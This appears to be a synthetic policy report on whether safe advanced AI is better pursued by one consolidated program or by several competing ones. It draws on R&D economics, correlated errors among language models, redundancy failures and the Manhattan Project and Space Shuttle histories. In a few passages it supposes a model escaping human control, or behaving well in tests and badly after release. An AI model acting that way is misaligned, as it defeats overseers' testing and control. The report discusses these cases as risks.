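# One Consolidated Program or Several Competing Ones for Safe Advanced AI

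## What is being chosen, and how AI development is organised now

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They keep many of their methods from one another and compete for customers, staff, chips and money. Since 2024, some researchers, officials and politicians have argued that rival firms should not build a technology this important, and that a government should gather the work into one national or allied effort. Others want the rivalry to continue or want something in between.

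A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A consolidated program is a single organisation that does all the frontier development in a country or alliance. Parallel programs are two or more separately managed efforts pursuing the same goal at the same time. For most people in this debate, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is a more advanced stage than AGI, in which AI is much smarter than people.

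The case for several competing programs is that if one laboratory's method turns out to be unsafe or a dead end, another may have tried a different one. But competitors also watch each other, and each may go faster than it would alone. A single program has no domestic competitor to race. It can pool chips and staff and work on one method for years, but if that method is wrong, there is no other domestic program to fall back on.

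### Four things that "one program" can mean

People who call for "one program" do not all want the same thing. They may want one owner, so that a single government, company or joint venture holds the assets and pays the bills. They may want one management, which decides what to train, when to stop and what to release. They may have in mind one technical approach, with everyone building the same kind of system and relying on the same methods to keep it safe. Or they may want one site, where the staff, the computers and the model weights sit behind one fence. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run it.)

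A single owner can have several managements, technical approaches and sites, while companies with different owners can share nearly the same approach. Suppose a government buys every frontier developer in its country and keeps two laboratories, each with its own director and data centre. One continues with today's large language models, and the other tries a design whose inner workings are easier to inspect. If the first design proves impossible to control, the government still has the second. Now suppose three private companies, with different owners and chief executives, all train nearly the same kind of model on nearly the same data. They compete commercially, but as insurance against a flaw in the method they are close to a single program, because the flaw would affect all three.

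AI development can be consolidated in its sites, its management or its technical approach, and much confusion comes from using an argument about one of these to settle another. The risk of stolen weights depends largely on how many sites there are and how well they are guarded. Racing depends on how many separate managements there are. In this report, a consolidated program is one under a single management, which may back one technical approach or several.

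### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

In the United States the frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Together those two valuations come to about half of what the US federal government spends in a year, so buying the frontier developers at market prices would be very expensive for a government.

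The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Many of their models are open, so anyone can download the weights. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think these models may trail those of the leading American laboratories by only a few months, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article they wrote for the Guardian. Merging the American companies into one program would still leave several programs in the world, because the Chinese developers would remain separate.

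The US government neither owns nor directs any of the American developers. In September 2026 all five, together with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a one-page White House accord that leaves them largely to police themselves. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that deals with them, but the companies' pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This arrangement is historically unusual, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts it with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state played a far larger role. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that the current arrangement leaves individual company heads to decide on releases that could eventually harm millions of people.

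### The proposal to merge the laboratories

The idea of a government takeover reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This was mainly a forecast, though he plainly thought the alternatives were worse.

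Aschenbrenner modelled the Project on the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect the army to employ AI researchers directly, though he did not rule it out. The cloud companies, the laboratories and the government would form a joint venture, and the laboratories would merge into it "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would provide the trillions of dollars needed for chips and power. The Project would therefore have one management, one research site, and a mix of private and public owners. He said little about whether the merged team should try more than one technical approach.

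He gives the most weight to theft. He doubts that any private company could protect model weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and he considers this almost enough reason on its own for a government project. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of a technology as powerful as a weapon. Courts, laws and elected governments have kept armies in check for centuries, he says, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". Finally, he argues that a merged laboratory could be safer because it could use part of its lead to proceed cautiously, while competing ones might all rush through the most dangerous period.

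The safety argument is weaker than the other two. Aschenbrenner also wants the merged laboratory to beat China, and his example of a hard decision is whether to delay a training run by three months while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The pressure to hurry would remain after a merger, but it would fall on a government instead of a company. He also admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent. The period covered by his forecast has not yet ended, but by December 2026 the American laboratories had not merged and the White House was asking them to hire auditors.

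Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, endorsed the idea in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

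The Commission's proposals were more modest than the name suggests. It asked for authority to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies" and for a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders, which obliges suppliers to fill them before others. Neither measure would merge any companies, so Congress could adopt both and end up with the same companies as before, with more funding and more urgency. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the incoming president, also took the Manhattan Project as a model but called for "moonshot" programs rather than a single one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the product of a year's work on the question, does describe a single secure effort, but concedes that setting one up "wouldn't be easy".

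Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, answered the Commission within a day. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) he called an AGI race a "suicide race". His objection to racing would apply equally to one American program or to five.

### The Apollo reply

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, favoured a large national program but proposed modelling it on the Apollo moon program rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen had worked on AI strategy at the State Department, and Craig Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. But civilians ran Apollo in public and spread its technology widely,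 whereas soldiers ran the Manhattan Project in secret for a single use.

They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology such as electricity than a wonder weapon, so the country that applies it best will gain more than the country that gets it first. Secrecy would slow its adoption and feed public distrust. A militarised project might also provoke a race with China to build power stations and data centres, which is work China excels at.

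Chessen and Martell also want the program to fund technical approaches that private investors don't favour, in case today's methods turn out not to be the best and China finds better ones. Their single national program would therefore support a variety of research on purpose. This reverses a common assumption, because it treats competing companies as likely to pursue the same approach and the government as having the means to try others. Their essay does not explain how a program meant to be open would protect dangerous model weights from theft, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry.

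### The Genesis Mission

The United States has a national AI program, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, traces its origins and those of its national laboratories to the Manhattan Project. McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission with the Apollo program.

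The order directs the Secretary of Energy to run one platform that combines the government's own resources: federal supercomputers, federal scientific data, and AI models for particular sciences. The aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The frontier developers remain separate, as suppliers and partners. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each appear separately in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its agreement as one to explore further joint work.

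Funding follows the same pattern. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and the Department of Energy had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Researchers on these projects get advanced AI models through industry partners.

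The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further awards made in October, which brought the first-year total to 297. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The funded projects include a digital twin of a fusion device, particle physics calculations and enzyme design. None of the listed projects aims to build a rival to the leading general-purpose models or to merge the companies that make them. The whole commitment is about a sixth of what OpenAI hoped to raise in one round. Genesis has one owner but many managers, sites and methods, and its purpose is to use AI for science.

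### The quarrel over nationalisation

In 2026 the debate shifted from secure sites to ownership of AI companies. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that markets discover what works by letting many firms try, and that this discovery stops once the government is a co-owner, because officials must then decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. He would deal with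 the dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman takes the other side in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), arguing that the state should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls this a "sovereignty question". In his account, a few untrustworthy men hold a weapon of mass destruction, and he cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

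Ackerman and Thierer mean different things by "one". Ackerman wants the state to own the laboratories. Thierer fears that a single owner will bring a single approach. That may happen, but a government can also own two laboratories and let them compete, and defence ministries have long paid rival contractors to work on the same weapon. Ackerman does not settle how many laboratories the state should run after seizing them, or what would make its managers more careful than the present ones. The minority stakes that Trump floated would change less. They would give the public a share of the profits but could leave the laboratories' management, methods and data centres as they are.

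### What the choice turns on

Knowing who would own a program and what it is named after is not enough to judge any of these proposals. A second program is a safeguard only if it can survive whatever causes the first to fail. If both share a flaw, the public has paid for two programs, and an accident could start in either. Splitting the work may also mean each program learns less, because an organisation usually gets better at one kind of work by doing it for many years.

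How much a merger would ease the race depends on where the competitive pressure comes from. Consolidation removes pressure from rival domestic laboratories, and may free money and time for safety, but it may make the race worse if the pressure comes mostly from China. Inspectors might find one program easier to monitor than five, yet a government with only one program would have nothing to compare it with and would find it hard to shut it down. If that program succeeded, whoever commanded it would hold a system that nobody else in the country could match, and every other government would have to decide how to respond.

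## How parallel programs insure against failure, and when they multiply danger

The economic case for parallel programs dates from the 1950s, when the US Air Force was choosing among missiles and aircraft unlike any it had bought before. Nelson made the case in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and developed it in a better-known 1961 article. He pointed out that early estimates of a new design's cost and performance are poor, but that early development is cheap compared with the later stages. The buyer should therefore fund several designs at first and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in, a practice procurement officials call down-selection.

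### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's example of a new fighter plane. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 0.4 probability of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 0.6 probability of revealing a poor one, which will also work in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months. The buyer can pay for one prototype or several, and finishes a good one if there is one.

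| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total if each month costs a further $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| One at a time, up to three | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The second prototype adds $10 million but lowers the expected total cost, because it cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60 percent to 36. The aircraft also arrives about seven months sooner. Further prototypes save less time and raise the expected cost. Three prototypes are best if a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million.

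The last row of the table reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. A patient buyer could instead build one, test it, and start another only if the first was poor. That plan is the cheapest but also the slowest. On these figures, it beats parallel work whenever a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer adds that the case for building one at a time is even stronger if each attempt teaches something useful for the next. The argument for parallel programs therefore depends a good deal on urgency. If a single AI program could take its time, as its supporters hope, it would have less need of parallel efforts.

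Each extra program also adds less than the one before. Suppose the quality of each design is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The better of two designs then averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of five 1.16. The second program therefore adds 0.56, while the fourth and fifth together add only 0.31. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers concluded there was little to gain beyond three or four parallel efforts. The gains shrink further if the designs resemble one another. When the correlation between any two is *r*, each of these figures is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

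AI meets some of Nelson's conditions. The uncertainty is very large, since nobody knows which method, if any, will keep a system much smarter than people under control. Experiments on small models are cheap. But RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* lists another condition, that early work substantially reduces the uncertainty, and results from a small model may not predict how a much larger one will behave.

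Nelson's model also has a buyer, the Air Force, which looks at the test results, picks one design and stops paying for the others. No one does this for the AI companies. Investors and customers choose among them partly on price and ability, and a laboratory with a weak safety method can stay in business for years. Their competition supplies the variety Nelson wanted but not the selection. A government would follow his model more closely if it funded several approaches and closed the weaker ones before they reached the expensive and dangerous stage.

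### One success, or one catastrophe

Whether several programs are safer than one depends on which risk people fear. If they fear that nobody will build a safe system, more programs help, because only one has to succeed. If they fear that somebody will cause a catastrophe, more programs add danger, because any one of them could cause it.

Running several programs can reduce the risk that none succeeds. If three programs each have a 40 percent chance of building a safe AGI, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 78 percent, compared with 40 percent for a single program.

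Now suppose that with probability 0.3 there is a flaw that makes all three programs fail, such as a training method that everyone uses and that can't produce a safe system. Each program's overall failure rate stays at 0.6, so half of its risk is common to all of them. If the flaw is absent, each program still fails for its own reasons with probability 3/7, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The chance of at least one success is then 0.7 × (1 − (3/7)³), or about 64.5 percent, which is roughly the chance with two independent programs. Adding more programs that share this flaw can't raise the chance above 70 percent.

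Extra programs raise the risk of catastrophe. If each program has a 5 percent chance of causing one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. To bring the combined risk back down to 5 percent, each program would have to cut its own risk to 1.7 percent. Similarity between programs, which weakens the insurance against failure, helps a little here. If all three would go wrong in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at 5 percent.

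| Programs | At least one success, independent (%) | At least one success, shared flaw (%) | At least one catastrophe, independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 64.5 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 22.6 |

As programs are added, the extra benefit shrinks much faster than the extra danger. Going from three programs to five raises the risk of catastrophe by about 8 percentage points, but if the programs share a flaw, it raises the chance of success by less than 5.

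How many programs are worth having depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a success would be. With these numbers and independent programs, a third is worth adding only if a catastrophe is less than about three times as bad as a success is good, and a second only if it is less than about five times as bad. Beyond eight times, even the first program isn't worth building. The fear of catastrophe therefore justifies exactly one program only in the fairly narrow range between about five and eight times. Supporters of consolidation can respond that a single program would run a much smaller risk than 5 percent because no domestic rival would be racing it.

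### Dead ends and disasters in AI

Many of the things that can go wrong at an AI laboratory hold back only that laboratory. It may run out of money, turn out to have incompetent managers, lose its data centre to a fire, or find that a promising line of research on control leads nowhere. In each case another laboratory can carry on, as a second spacecraft can fly while the first is grounded.

Other failures harm everyone, whichever laboratory is responsible. A model may escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon, or thieves may copy the weights of a dangerous system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats loss of control as a danger with no counterpart in earlier arms races, because all of humanity could lose. A careful laboratory offers little protection against such failures, because building a safe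 AGI doesn't prevent another company from building an unsafe one, though the careful laboratory's systems might help contain the damage.

The same flaw can be a dead end or a disaster, depending on when engineers find it. For example, a training method might make a model behave well in tests and badly afterwards. If engineers discover the problem before release, the laboratory loses a year or so, and a rival with a better method can go ahead. If they discover it only when the model is running power grids and writing the code for its successor, the rival's method comes too late. Parallel programs are therefore worth most when testing is good enough to catch such flaws before release, because adding programs without good testing mostly adds places where a disaster can start.

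### How alike the programs are

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases from aviation and space. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason, and the rocket broke up.

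The usual remedy is to build the backup differently. Experiments suggest that this is safer than using identical copies, but less safe than truly independent backups would be. One reason, according to Downer, is that designers from the same professional culture who are given the same description of a problem tend to produce similar designs. This applies directly to AI, where researchers move between laboratories, read the same papers, and train their models on much of the same text.

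Researchers can measure part of this likeness by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 71 models and the other by 349. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On the second set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

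Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. This weakens the case for relying on variety among frontier models, which are the most accurate. The comparison with random guessing does exaggerate the problem, since some wrong answers would tempt even people working independently.

Comparing models two at a time can also miss the case that matters most for insurance, when all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs predicted a little over 2 percent. Chen takes the excess as a sign of a common cause that no pairwise figure can capture, much like the shared flaw in the example above. With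 only 17 such problems, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 8 percent, and a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same excess.

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, so it also matters how much information the second model adds. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, the models provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

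Taking a checker from another family of models may help only a little. If two models err with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both err is *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to pairs drawn from 15 models, using the models' internal activity to tell which claims they accepted as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly. Making the checker more accurate would often help more than making its errors less correlated with those of the model it checks.

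The shared flaw in the three-program example gives the programs' failures a correlation of 0.29. That is close to what Gorbett and colleagues found between families, so the example is not especially pessimistic. The comparison is only a rough guide, though, because accepting a false statement is very different from losing control of an AI system. None of these tests measures how often two laboratories' safety methods would fail together, but they do make it hard to believe that their failures would be independent.

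Someone must also be able to tell which program got things right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the correct answer. A majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The Air Force that Nelson described could find its best aircraft by flying the prototypes. A government choosing among AI safety methods would need a test about as reliable, and polling the laboratories would not provide one.

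Similar programs may also be more likely to rush their releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms are more likely to race each other into releasing too early when their technologies are closely correlated. If so, having several similar programs provides less insurance against failure and makes premature release more likely.

### How backups backfire

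Adding a backup can also change what it is meant to protect. The political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways this happens in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about whether extra guards would make American nuclear plants safer. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages from the article.

The first danger is that the new part causes the others to fail. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy the aircraft. In Downer's example, the engines are deliberately unreliable. Each fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion. A single working engine can keep the plane in the air. The chance of losing the aircraft on a given flight is then 10 percent with one engine, 2.8 percent with two and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing reasoned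 similarly, with very different probabilities, when it gave the 777 two engines.

Choosing the number of engines is the closest engineering parallel to the choice between AI programs, because the calculation includes both ordinary breakdowns and explosions. Two engines are much better than one, since an ordinary breakdown is nine times as common as an explosion. With two, total loss of power is already rare, and each further engine mainly adds another chance of an explosion. If AI programs are like this, the best number is small but may well be more than one, and it falls as the share of failures that harm everybody rises.

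Sagan's next problem is shirking, in which people take less care because they believe someone else will catch the mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected this in the crash of NASA's Genesis space probe (unrelated to the AI mission of the same name). More than a hundred people had taken part in reviews of the probe, yet it flew with switches that seem to have been upside down. An AI laboratory might likewise neglect a hard safety problem because it expects another to solve it.

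Finally, backups can lead to overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel safer. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened both of the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its rockets. The managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first. Sagan's account doesn't rule out other explanations for that decision, including pressure to launch on time and years of gradually accepting more risk.

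Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guarded site to test Sagan's hypotheses. The results supported those about common-cause failure and shirking. Overcompensation did no harm by itself, but it left the site more exposed to a common-cause failure. Because the simulation took its structure from Sagan's hypotheses, it is better evidence that they are consistent with one another than that they are true. Ghaffarzadegan also cites a critic who thinks Sagan overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

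Not all of this carries over to AI companies. Sagan's guards and O-rings were meant to back each other up, and people relied on them for that reason. OpenAI was not founded as a backup for Google, and its staff have little cause to feel safer because Google exists. Shirking and overcompensation seem more likely inside a single government program with an official backup team, where managers could cite that team as a reason to press on. The exploding engine is a risk under either arrangement.

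### The unilateralist's curse

With several programs, there are also several people who can each decide to release something dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this is a problem even if all of them are careful, honest and concerned only for the common good. Each must judge whether an action would do more good than harm, and each may be wrong. When any of them can act alone, the action goes ahead if the most optimistic one favours it.

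In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the true value *V* of the action with an independent random error. When *V* is negative, the chance that at least one agent wrongly thinks it positive is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. Suppose the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the error. A single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent.

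Publishing a model's weights is the sort of decision the theory describes. Each of the five American frontier developers judges for itself whether publication is safe, so one can publish even if the other four would refuse to. No company can take back weights once they are published.

A single program would remove the curse, but it would leave the decision to one fallible judge, who is wrong 16 percent of the time in this example. If a release instead required a majority vote of the five developers, and their errors were independent, they would wrongly approve it about 3 percent of the time. The curse therefore comes from the right to act alone, not from the number of programs. Five laboratories under a rule that binds them all could do better than one, although their errors are probably correlated, which would reduce the advantage.

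Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents could share their reasoning, defer to each other, or require stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, an agent in a group of four should act only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* builds on this last idea, and points out that the curse afflicts only people who ignore what they could learn from others' restraint. A rational developer who noticed that four equally informed rivals had held back would take that as a reason for doubt. This is correct in theory, but in practice a company may not know why its rivals have held back, or may attribute their caution to timidity.

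*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also raises a historical objection, that people who acted without waiting for general consent have often done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Some cases do support it, such as that of the grazier who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. But a rule that stopped every lone actor would also have stopped many reformers and inventors. The argument for collective decisions is strongest where a mistake would be very large and impossible to undo, as the release of a dangerous AI model could be.

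### The Manhattan Project's parallel methods

People who want a single AI program often cite the Manhattan Project, and Nelson cited it as an example of parallel research. It was both a single program and a parallel one, because General Leslie Groves ran one organisation that pursued several methods at once for nearly everything it needed.

In May 1942 the American bomb effort had five possible ways of producing material for a weapon, and its leaders expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of those leaders, warned his colleague Vannevar Bush that if they dropped some of the methods then, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Scherer's reading of the record supports this warning, since the scientists' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In October 1942 the scientists told Groves that they could estimate how much material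 a bomb would need to within a factor of ten. He later wrote that he felt like a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

The project dropped the centrifuge that November. It went ahead with two ways of separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and with plutonium as a backup. The laboratory at Los Alamos worked on two main bomb designs. In the gun design, an explosive charge shoots one piece of material into another. In the implosion design, explosives all around a plutonium core squeeze it. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, implosion had a low priority because the gun seemed so simple and practical.

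In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which scientists had made by a different process. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would therefore start before the two pieces of plutonium had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements confirmed this, and on 17 July the project gave up the plutonium gun, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The gun would still work with uranium, but neither separation process was producing uranium that was rich enough. Lenfle points out that the project therefore had no workable combination of bomb design and material that summer.

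Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion, the neglected backup. A small group had worked on it since the beginning and had enough results to build on. The design was ready in February 1945. The project tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July and used it against Nagasaki on 9 August. Without that group, Groves would have had expensive reactors making plutonium but no weapon that could use it.

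The crisis was the kind of dead end that parallel work insures against best. The fault lay in one combination of material and design, and physicists could measure it in the laboratory a year before anyone tried to explode a plutonium bomb. The backup worked on different principles, so the fault didn't affect it. A backup method for controlling AI would need similar luck, with the main method failing visibly, early, and for a reason the backup didn't share.

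Uranium needed a different solution. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using a third process, thermal diffusion, to enrich the uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, and by the following spring the three processes were working in sequence. Lenfle argues that the project had until then treated its methods as competitors, and that it escaped the crisis partly by combining them. This was much easier with one management in charge of all the plants. Separate companies competing for the same contract would have had little reason to give a rival their partly enriched uranium.

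The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a single management can run a variety of methods and benefit from it, which weakens the claim that only competing organisations can provide insurance. But it is only one case, and it is famous because it succeeded. Its leaders were also in a great hurry because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Lenfle thinks that with more time they would probably have done more basic research before building anything.

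The history of thermal diffusion counts against a single program. The project's leaders rejected the process at the outset as unpromising. It was available in 1944 only because the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it independently for the Navy. If one AI program employed every leading researcher in the country, there might be nobody outside it to develop the methods it rejected.

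## Space launch: what dependence on one system cost and what a backup bought

The United States has tried both arrangements in space. In the early 1980s, it moved nearly all government satellites and probes onto one vehicle, the Space Shuttle. Since 2014, NASA has paid two companies to carry astronauts in spacecraft with different designs.

### One vehicle for nearly everything

On 4 July 1982, the day the Shuttle completed its test flights, President Reagan named it the primary launch system for both military and civil missions. The reasoning was largely economic. A reusable fleet needs much the same launch pads, workshops and staff whether it flies five times a year or twenty, so more flights lower the cost of each one. NASA had promised to make space operations "routine and economical", and it could keep that promise only if almost every payload went on the Shuttle. The government therefore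 planned to stop buying most of the Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets that had launched its satellites.

Under one early plan, the Shuttle would fly once a week. In 1985 NASA flew it nine times and was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that nine flights had already strained the system and that NASA would probably have missed its target of 15 for 1986.

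The Air Force had objected to the policy before the accident. Its under secretary, Edward Aldridge, also ran the office in charge of spy satellites. He thought it reckless to depend on four orbiters for every important military payload, since a fault in one would ground them all, and he wanted a "complementary" rocket that could lift the heaviest satellites. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, fought the idea because each satellite moved off the Shuttle would raise the cost of the remaining flights. In February 1985 a presidential directive let the Air Force buy ten rockets in return for committing to at least a third of the Shuttle's flights over the next ten years.

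Beggs's arithmetic was right, and it gave the main program a reason to oppose its own backup. A single AI program would have a similar incentive, because its data centres would cost nearly as much half empty as full. Its managers could argue that any money or chips spent on an alternative made the main program less efficient.

### How the schedule weighed on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in such cold weather. A NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, partly because the backup O-ring reassured them. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion.

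The schedule had also left engineers too little time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. On 19 January inspectors examined that mission's boosters and found erosion of an O-ring in the same type of joint that failed on Challenger nine days later. The finding reached a lower-level review the day before the launch, too late for the formal one. It might not have changed the decision to launch, because engineers had seen such erosion on earlier flights and NASA had kept flying. The shuttle's brakes had also been badly damaged on the previous mission. The manager responsible for the brakes didn't learn how badly until two days after the accident, although Challenger was due to land on a Florida runway where shuttles had had brake problems before.

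Other parts of the program were short of time and money too. NASA had cut the orbiters' spares budget and received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, so technicians took parts from one orbiter to make another ready. For Challenger's last flight, they took 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters. Two ageing simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Some contractors at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned lift-off.

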